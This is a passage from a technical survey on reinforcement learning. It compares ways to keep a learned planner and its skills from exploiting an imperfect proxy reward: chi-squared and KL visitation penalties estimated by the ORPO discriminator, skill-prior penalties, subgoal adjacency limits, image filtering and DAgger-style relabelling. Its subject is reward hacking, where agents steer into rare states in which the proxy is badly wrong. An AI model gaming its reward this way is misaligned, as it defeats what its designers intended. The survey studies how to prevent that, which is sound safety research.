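This task still allows a comparison of KL with chi-squared. The best true rewards were close, at 16.81 and 16.94, but the KL runs were less consistent. Another language model chose the trained models' answers over the reference's 52% to 54% of the time under chi-squared, but 12% to 54% of the time under KL. The KL runs used the K3 estimator in the loss as their penalty. Shah and colleagues found that this combination gives an incorrect gradient, so the implementation may account for some of the difference.

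### Why chi-squared penalises rare states more

The chi-squared divergence between visitation distributions is

χ²(d_new ‖ d_old) = Σₓ d_new(x)² / d_old(x) − 1,

where x is a state, or a state and an action together. It averages the ratio d_new/d_old over the agent's new visits and subtracts 1, while KL averages the logarithm of the ratio. For example, suppose there are two states, one common and one rare, and the new policy spends 10% of its time in the rare one.

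| Rare state's share of old visits | KL | Chi-squared | Square root of chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.1% | 0.37 | 9.8 | 3.1 |
| 0.001% | 0.83 | 1,000 | 32 |

Between the last two rows, the rare state becomes a hundred times rarer. KL roughly doubles, while chi-squared grows about a hundredfold.

A proxy reward can be very wrong in a rare state and still correlate well with the true reward overall. Suppose both rewards are scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and their correlation is r. The proxy's error, meaning the proxy minus r times the true reward, then has a variance of 1 − r² under that policy. A state that makes up a share p of the reference policy's visits adds p times its squared error to that variance, so its error can be as large as √((1 − r²)/p). At a share of 0.001%, that is about 316 times √(1 − r²). An agent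 that spends 10% of its time in that state can therefore have an average error of about 32 times √(1 − r²). The factor of 32 is also the square root of the chi-squared value in the table. The KL divergence of 0.83 is too small to indicate an error that large.

Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a guarantee:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × ( gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) χ²) ),

with both gains measured over the reference policy, in standard deviations. An agent trained on the proxy minus a suitable multiple of √χ² therefore maximises a lower bound on the true improvement. The bound can be too pessimistic to help, though. They construct tasks in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero.

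In the experiments, chi-squared beat KL on all four tasks in the table when the penalty covered states and actions together, but the difference was large only on the tomato task. When the penalty covered states alone, chi-squared did worse than KL on the traffic and pandemic tasks.

### Estimating the penalty with a discriminator

With continuous states, nobody can count visits to each one. ORPO (Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization), the algorithm that Laidlaw and colleagues introduce, estimates the ratio with a discriminator, a network trained to tell the agent's experience from the reference policy's. For each state and action x it outputs a number h(x), and training minimises

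E_new[ ln(1 + e^(−h(x))) ] + E_old[ ln(1 + e^(h(x))) ].

The best possible output is h(x) = ln( d_new(x) / d_old(x) ). If a state makes up 10% of new visits and 0.1% of old ones, h should be ln 100, or about 4.6. Each round of ORPO works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and the reference policy, and collect experience from both.
2. Train the discriminator to tell them apart.
3. Subtract a penalty from the reward at each of the agent's steps. For KL the penalty is λh, and for chi-squared it is λ(e^h − 1) divided by the square root of the estimated divergence.
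4. Update the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning on the reduced reward.

Because the penalty is part of the reward, the agent can learn to avoid actions that lead to unfamiliar states later. The penalty is negative in states the agent visits less often than the reference did, so the agent also earns a bonus for visiting them.

The estimate is least reliable for states missing from the reference data. If 1,000 reference steps include no overhanging tile, such tiles could still make up as much as 0.3% of the reference's visits. If an agent spends 10% of its time on them, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 33 to infinity.

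A discriminator can also fail because it hasn't trained long enough. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that ORPO agents still visited some states and actions that the reference policy rarely or never did. They attribute this to the discriminator getting only a few updates per round, which leaves its estimates inaccurate. Training the discriminator longer significantly reduced these visits.

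They also bound the discriminator's average error and show that it shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so cutting the error tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data. The average covers only states the reference policy visited, so the bound doesn't apply to states that policy never reached.

In the insulin and pandemic simulations, Liu and colleagues detected no visits to states outside the reference data, and the discriminator's outputs stayed small for every policy. They suspect their discriminator was still undertrained or couldn't recognise rare events. Their measure of unfamiliar visits relies on the discriminator, so it would miss any states the discriminator misses. Laidlaw and colleagues had found that ORPO's discriminator closely matched the exact log ratios in the insulin task, but a good match over common glucose levels doesn't rule out errors at rare ones.

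More inputs make the problem harder. A discriminator for a camera-based robot could separate old images from new ones by their lighting, and so penalise the agent for working at a different time of day. It could also miss a few centimetres of overhang that change which grips are safe. The networks in ORPO's four non-language tasks had only two layers of 256 units, and none of those tasks involved a robot with a camera.

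ORPO also caps the penalty at each step, because training without a cap failed with arithmetic errors. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller had little effect on the results in these tasks. In theory, a state the reference never visits gets an infinite penalty, but the cap makes that penalty finite, so a large enough reward can outweigh it.

A stronger penalty doesn't reliably fix a poor estimate. In the insulin task, the agent trained with the KL penalty on visits to states and actions scored −118.5 thousand at the highest strength tested, much worse than the reference policy it was supposed to stay close to. This may be because a large penalty strength λ amplifies the discriminator's errors along with its correct outputs.

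Liu and colleagues also propose training the agent against the worst reward function that has correlation r with the proxy. This training gave better worst-case results than ORPO, but it depends on the same estimated ratio.

### What a visitation penalty would do to a planner

None of these experiments includes a planner, so applying them to one is an inference. For a planner and a skill, the visitation KL over states, commands and actions splits into two terms:

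KL(d_new(s, z, a) ‖ d_old(s, z, a)) = KL(d_new(s, z) ‖ d_old(s, z)) + E[ KL(π(a | s, z) ‖ π₀(a | s, z)) ],

assuming the reference policy π₀ generated the old data. The last term is the visited-state penalty on the skill. The term before it measures the shift in the states and commands the skill meets, which an action penalty leaves out. Suppose 1% of the old grasps were at the table edge, and the planner now grasps only there with an unchanged skill. The action penalty is zero, while the visitation KL is ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats.

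The penalty influences the planner only if the designer subtracts it from the planner's own reward. In the feedback argument, grasps at the edge of the table came to earn 0.38 more than grasps in the middle. If the planner simply chooses between the two for each grasp, then under a KL visitation penalty with λ = 0.1 it does best by grasping at the edge 31% of the time, and with λ = 1, 1.5% of the time. With a penalty of λ√χ², any λ above about 0.038 keeps the share at 1%, and with any smaller λ the planner does best by grasping only at the edge. Visiting the edge less often also means training the skill less there, which would weaken the feedback between the planner's choices and the skill's changes.

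The bonus for neglected states could also give the planner some reason to return to a skill it has stopped calling, such as lift.

However, the penalty also applies to useful new states. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that their bound can't improve when doing better requires states the reference policy never visits or actions it never takes. The tile task is such a case if no demonstration included an overhanging tile. A strong penalty keeps the arm away from the edge, so the tiles stay on the table, while a weak or capped one lets the arm go there but may do little to favour a gentle grip over a hard one, because neither appears there in the old data. An action penalty can still favour the gentle grip at the edge if the reference policy extrapolates well.

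A designer could reduce this drawback by choosing what the discriminator receives. ORPO has a state-only version for tasks where the reward depends only on the state. A discriminator that received only grip force would not register the move to the edge and would penalise an increase in hard grips anywhere. But it would compare only how often each level of force was used overall. If 12% of grips in the old data were hard, and tiles made up 12% of the arm's new grasps, the arm could grip every tile hard and every block gently without any penalty.

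## Restricting the planner's commands or collecting new reference data

A visitation penalty discourages the planner from entering unfamiliar states. Several systems instead limit the planner's commands, so that the skills mostly receive commands like those they trained on. This gives less control over which states the arm reaches, because a series of familiar commands can still take it somewhere new. A designer can also let the planner reach new states and then ask an expert what the skill should do there. Ross and colleagues' algorithm DAgger works this way, and it could supply the data that the stored-state and Fisher-weighted penalties lack.

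### A penalty on the choice of command

SPiRL, the system that Skill-Critic extends, trains only its planner on the new task. Pertsch, Lee and Lim introduced it in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors* (2020). As in Skill-Critic, a command is ten numbers, and the planner has a reference policy μ₀(z | s) learned from recordings, here called the skill prior. The planner μ maximises

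Σ [ r(s, z) − α KL( μ(z | s) ‖ μ₀(z | s) ) ],

where r(s, z) is the total reward collected while the command runs. Pertsch and colleagues set the target for the average divergence at 1 nat per command in a maze and 5 nats in two robot tasks.

The frozen network that turns a command into actions doesn't take the state as input, so a given command produces the same actions in every state. Pertsch and colleagues also tried a version that takes the state as input, but the planner sometimes learned less well with it. They suspect this was because the same command then had different effects in different states.

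In the block-stacking test, SPiRL learned from 37,000 recorded sequences with five blocks and then had to build towers from eleven. It stacked 3.5 blocks on average, while the best alternative stacked 1.5. SPiRL was also the only method to reach the goal in a maze four times larger than the mazes in its training data. A planner with the same skills but no prior rarely stacked a block, because most of the commands it tried were useless in the situation it was in.

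The prior has to act as a penalty throughout training, not just as a starting point. When Pertsch and colleagues started the planner at the prior but then trained it with the usual bonus for randomness, it quickly moved away from the prior and learned much more slowly. With the penalty, a planner that started from random weights could get stuck exploring only a small set of states where it matched the prior closely. They avoided this by drawing every command from the prior for the first 500,000 steps.

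A target of 1 nat per command still allows large changes in where the arm goes. If the prior gives a push towards the table edge a probability of 0.4 at every decision, a planner that always pushes towards the edge diverges from the prior by ln(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92 nats per command, which is below the target. Under the prior, ten such pushes in a row would happen about once in 9,500 attempts, but this planner makes them every time. Once the tile hangs over the edge, the prior has no data about which command should come next, so its output there is extrapolation, as it is for the robot hand's reference policy.

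The quality of the recordings also matters. The average stack height fell from 3.5 blocks to 2.0 when random actions made up half of the training data, and to 1.0 when they made up three-quarters.

*Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* applies one penalty to the planner's choice of skill and another to its decision about when to stop a skill. The second penalty could matter for the tile task, because a push that runs too long can also reach the edge. If the pretrained planner stops a push with probability 0.2 at each step, then never stopping adds 0.22 nats to the penalty at each step, or about 9 nats over a 40-step push.

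The language-guided system did better than the other methods on five of six long tasks in ALFRED, a household simulator. On the three tasks that take around 200 steps, only this system and a variant of it succeeded at all. Part of the lead probably came from better skills, because before this training its pretrained planner and skills completed 52% of a set of shorter household tasks, compared with 47% for the next best method. The ablations change how the system learns its skills, so they don't isolate the effect of the penalties.

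### What freezing does not fix

Freezing a skill stops it from drifting but doesn't make it competent in new states. At the edge, the frozen two-weight gripper still acts on whatever its starting weights happen to produce, and the frozen skills in Skill-Critic's racing comparison kept hitting the wall.

A frozen skill can also behave in new ways if the planner sends it unusual commands. SPiRL limits each of the ten numbers in a command to between −2 and 2, and its training pushes the recorded commands toward a standard Gaussian distribution. Under that distribution, only about 1 in 59,000 commands is as far from the centre as one with every number at 2. The network has probably never trained on anything like that command, but it still decodes it into actions, and only the KL penalty discourages the planner from using it.

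*Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* (2021) reduces the number of unfamiliar inputs by giving the low-level skills no information about the task. A simulated two-legged robot first learns to reach target body positions in an empty world. The method then freezes this low-level policy and trains two higher levels, one to choose which parts of the body to control and one to set the targets. The robot uses the same skills to clear hurdles, duck under bars, climb stairs, shoot a ball and balance a pole. On every task, the system did as well as or better than one general-purpose skill.

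The skills receive only readings from the robot's own body, so a hurdle never appears in their input. By Salter and colleagues' theorem, leaving the hurdle out can only reduce the shift they encounter. But the physics can change without any sign of it in the input. With a pole balanced on the robot, for example, the same joint movements have different consequences, yet the skills' inputs might look normal.

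### Subgoals within reach

A planner that issues subgoals can also ask for something too far away. HRAC, which Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, discourages any subgoal that the agent could not reach before the next command. If d is the smallest expected number of steps to the subgoal and the planner gives a command every k steps, the planner loses

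η · max(d/k − 1, 0).

The experiments set k to 10 and η to 20. With these values, a subgoal 15 steps away adds 10 to the planner's loss, while any subgoal within 10 steps adds nothing.

In principle, the limit doesn't reduce what the planner can achieve if the world is deterministic and the skill always takes the shortest route. The planner can then replace a distant subgoal with the point the agent would reach after k steps on the way to it, and the agent will behave the same way until the next command.

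*Adjacency constraint for efficient hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2021) extends the result to worlds with randomness. The possible loss depends on a number m, which measures how much the chance of arriving in any given state can change when the planner replaces a subgoal with the states it actually leads to. The two terms of the published bound add up to

loss ≤ m k R / (2(1 − γ)²),

where R is the largest reward per step and γ is the discount factor per command. With k = 10, R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 50,000 times m. No policy can earn more than 1,000 in total, so the bound is informative only if m is below 0.02. It also assumes a perfect low-level policy, and a pretrained grasp at the table edge may be far from perfect.

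Nobody can calculate d exactly in a large task, so HRAC trains a network to predict whether two states are within k steps of each other. It labels a pair as adjacent if the agent has gone from one to the other within k steps in a single run. Zhang and colleagues compared HRAC with HIRO, a leading earlier method, on two grid worlds and three tasks with a four-legged robot, with five runs each. HRAC matched HIRO in a maze with frequent rewards and learned faster and performed better on the other four tasks. They report learning curves without a table of final scores. A version of HRAC given exact adjacency information did about as well as the version using the learned network.

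HRAC wasn't designed to preserve pretrained behaviour, and both of its levels learn from scratch. It measures a command's distance from the current state rather than from old data. A 40-centimetre push may be too far for one command, but HRAC would allow eight 5-centimetre pushes that leave the tile in the same place. In the KL sum for visitation distributions, the rule mainly limits the term for new commands in a given state, so the term for new states can still grow.

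HRAC also rewards the low-level policy only for approaching its subgoal. If the subgoal is a gripper position, a harder grip that saves a few tiles doesn't directly increase the skill's reward, so there is less pressure to break a grip limit than when both levels learn from the task reward. But nothing keeps the grip gentle, and it could drift while the skill learns to reach positions faster.

*Topological Necessities* (2026) ties the limit more closely to the skill's training data. Its low-level policy learns to reach targets taken from later moments in the same recording, and distant targets fall outside its training. The system finds narrow passages that successful recordings share, then splits long stretches of a route at further narrow points. These intermediate targets come from the recordings, so a route over the table edge would be missing if no successful recording had used it.

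### Filtering generated subgoal images

Some robot planners generate an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, and the skill then works toward that image. The image may show progress on the wrong task, or contain visual errors that make the skill perform worse. *GHIL-Glue* (Hatch, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems. Its system generates four to eight candidate images, a classifier estimates how likely each is to show progress on the instruction, and the skill receives only the highest-scoring image.

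The classifier learns from pairs of images in successful recordings. To make negative examples, the researchers attach the wrong instruction, swap in an unrelated goal image, or reverse the order of the two images. They also apply different random crops and colour changes to the current image and the goal image when they train the skill and the classifier. The standard practice of changing both images in the same way doesn't prepare a skill for a generated image whose colours differ from the camera's.

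They tested both changes on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot attempts five instructions in a row. The test scene was not in the training data. The table gives the average number of instructions completed. SuSIE generates single images, and UniPi generates short videos.

| Version | SuSIE | UniPi |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.94 | 1.02 |
| Filter only | 2.96 | 1.36 |
| Separate image changes only | 3.51 | 1.10 |
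| Both | 3.69 | 1.56 |

For SuSIE, filtering hardly helped until the skill could cope with the generated images, because a better command doesn't help much if the skill can't carry it out. When the researchers kept the filter but removed the separate image changes only from the skill's training, the score was 2.93.

On a real robot arm, the full method raised SuSIE's successes from 65 to 84 out of 120 attempts across four tasks, a 29% relative increase. Hatch and colleagues report 23%, apparently because they divided by the improved score instead of the original.

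Unlike an average KL divergence, the filter caps how much more likely the planner can make any one image. Picking from eight independent samples can make an image at most eight times as likely as it was under the generator. The cap applies to each choice separately, so a sequence of ten choices could become about a billion times as likely.

The classifier can be wrong in unfamiliar scenes because it was trained on old recordings too. When the instruction was to put a banana in a drawer, it ranked images of the banana going into a bowl higher. Hatch and colleagues suggest that the training data contained many examples of objects going into bowls. The robot recovered and the later images showed the drawer, but a tile pushed off a table is harder to get back.

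The filter also rates subgoals by progress on the task, without checking whether the skill can reach them. Hatch and colleagues suggest that future work could check reachability with a value function for the skill, but that function would also have to extrapolate beyond its training data.

| System | What stays fixed on the new task | Limit on the planner | What the experiments measure |
|---|---|---|---|
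| SPiRL, from Pertsch and colleagues | Skills | KL penalty on commands | Rewards and tasks completed |
| *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* | Skills | KL penalties on the choice of skill and on stopping | Task success |
| *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* | Skills | No penalty towards old behaviour | Rewards on obstacle and balance tasks |
| HRAC, from Zhang and colleagues | Nothing | Penalty on distant subgoals | Rewards and task success |
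| GHIL-Glue, from Hatch and colleagues | Planner and skills | Filter on generated images | Instructions completed |

None of these measures would reveal a violated grip limit if the task still succeeded. Frozen skills have zero divergence from pretraining by construction, even if they behave badly in a new state.

### Having an expert label new states

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, extends the training data to the states the learner actually reaches. It works in rounds:

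1. An expert performs the task, and the learner clones the recorded actions.
2. The learner acts, with the expert taking some of the actions in early rounds if the designer wishes.
3. The expert says what they would have done in each state the learner reached.
4. The designer adds these labels to all the earlier data and retrains the learner.
5. After the last round, the designer keeps the policy that performed best in any round.

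The advantage over plain cloning comes from how mistakes add up. Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step as long as it stays in states the expert visits, and each bad step costs 1. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is at most ε. After that it may be in a state the expert never visited, where nothing is known about its behaviour, so every one of the remaining T − t + 1 steps could be bad. The expected cost is therefore at most

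ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of T. At ε = 0.001, that is 5 bad steps in a task of 100 steps and 500 in a task of 1,000. The bound is fairly tight in the worst case. If the first mistake ruins every later step, the exact figures are 4.9 and 368.

Now suppose instead that the policy makes a mistake with probability ε in the states it visits itself. Imagine a series of agents, where agent t follows the learner for t steps and then hands over to the expert. Agent 0 is the expert, and agent T is the learner. Two neighbouring agents differ only in who acts at step t, in a state that the learner has reached. If the expert could limit the damage from any single mistake to u, that difference is at most uε on average. Adding up all T differences gives

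extra cost ≤ uTε.

With u = 5 and the same ε, the extra cost is at most 0.5 over 100 steps and 5 over 1,000 steps.

The linear bound depends on several conditions:

- Mistakes must be recoverable. If a tile falls on the floor and even the expert can't retrieve it, u can be as large as T, and the bound grows with the square of T again.
- The expert must be able to give a good label in any state the learner reaches, including states the expert would never have entered.
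- One policy must be able to fit all the pooled data well. The value of ε may be higher than under plain cloning because the learner has more situations to master.
- The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, and the retraining method must do nearly as well over all rounds as the best fixed policy. Ross and colleagues can guarantee this for certain convex losses, but a neural network's loss isn't convex.

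The proof also assumes that the environment stays the same, but a jointly trained planner is part of the skill's environment. If the planner keeps learning after the last round of labels, the skill's error rate applies only to the old distribution of states. The new error can be up to C times the old one, where C is the largest ratio of new to old visit frequency for any state. Labelling therefore has to continue for as long as the planner changes, or the designer has to freeze the planner before the final rounds.

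### Recomputing the penalties

Ross and colleagues' method suggests a way to refresh the penalties, though they did not study penalties themselves. The designer runs the current planner and skills, records the states and commands, and has an expert label them. The designer then uses the old and new data together to train a new reference policy, rebuild the stored-state buffer, and recompute the Fisher entries at the new policy's weights. Without the old data, the penalties would stop protecting the grip on blocks.

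For the two-weight gripper, suppose that the experts grip gently at the edge 88% of the time, as they do elsewhere, and that edge states make up half of the new buffer. The table shows the penalty for moving w₂ to −5 and the coefficient λ that would cancel the gain of 0.42 per visit if the planner always used the edge.

| Share of data at the edge | Stored-state penalty | λ needed | Fisher-weighted penalty | λ needed |
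|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | None is enough | 0 | None is enough |
| 1% | 0.023 | 18 | 0.013 | 32 |
| 50% | 1.16 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

At 50%, the coefficients are small enough that the skill could still learn in other situations. The Fisher-weighted penalty will still fall almost to zero if the new reference puts nearly all its probability on one choice, so the stored-state penalty is more reliable.

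### Why labels from the old skill are not enough

Expert labels are expensive, so a designer could label the new states with the frozen pretrained skill π₀ instead. This would increase coverage and strengthen the penalties just as much, but the penalties would preserve whatever π₀ happens to do in those edge states.

When the gripper's second weight starts at −4, it grips gently at the edge only 12% of the time. If the buffer contains no edge states, a skill that learns to grip gently there incurs no stored-state penalty. If edge states labelled by π₀ make up half the buffer, the same skill incurs a penalty of 0.76 nats, which pushes it back towards a hard grip. The extra labels add no information about what the engineers want. They turn the stored-state penalty into the visited-state penalty, because both now compare the skill with π₀ in the states the planner visits.

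Labels from the current skill are worse because they let the reference change along with the skill. If the designer replaces the reference with a fresh copy of the skill after every round and allows a divergence of 0.1 nats each time, the gripper could go from gripping gently 88% of the time to 5% in about five rounds without exceeding the per-round limit.

Some labels are valid without an expert. GHIL-Glue's separate image changes work because changing a picture's colours doesn't change the right action, so the recorded action is still a correct label. Hatch and colleagues would ideally have trained the skill directly on generated images, but they had no clear way to produce images that matched what happened next in the recordings. Moving a tile over the edge, however, may change which action is right.

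Another method treats a state the agent reached as if it had been the subgoal, so the actions that led there become correct labels for reaching it. *Topological Necessities* trains its low-level policy on targets of this kind. But these labels only show how to reach a state, so if the arm gripped a tile hard on the way, the hard grip is labeled correct too.

HERAKLES trains a skill further in the states that the planner produces, which can make the skill more competent there. But a designer who wants to keep a grip limit still needs labels that encode it.

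These labels can cover less than a full demonstration. Engineers may not know the best way to move a gripper around an overhanging tile, but they can still say how hard it is allowed to close. They could label only the force and leave the movement out of the penalty. To save effort, they could also label only the states where several models of the demonstrator disagree, which is when Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator queries the demonstrator. This would miss any state where all the models are wrong in the same way.
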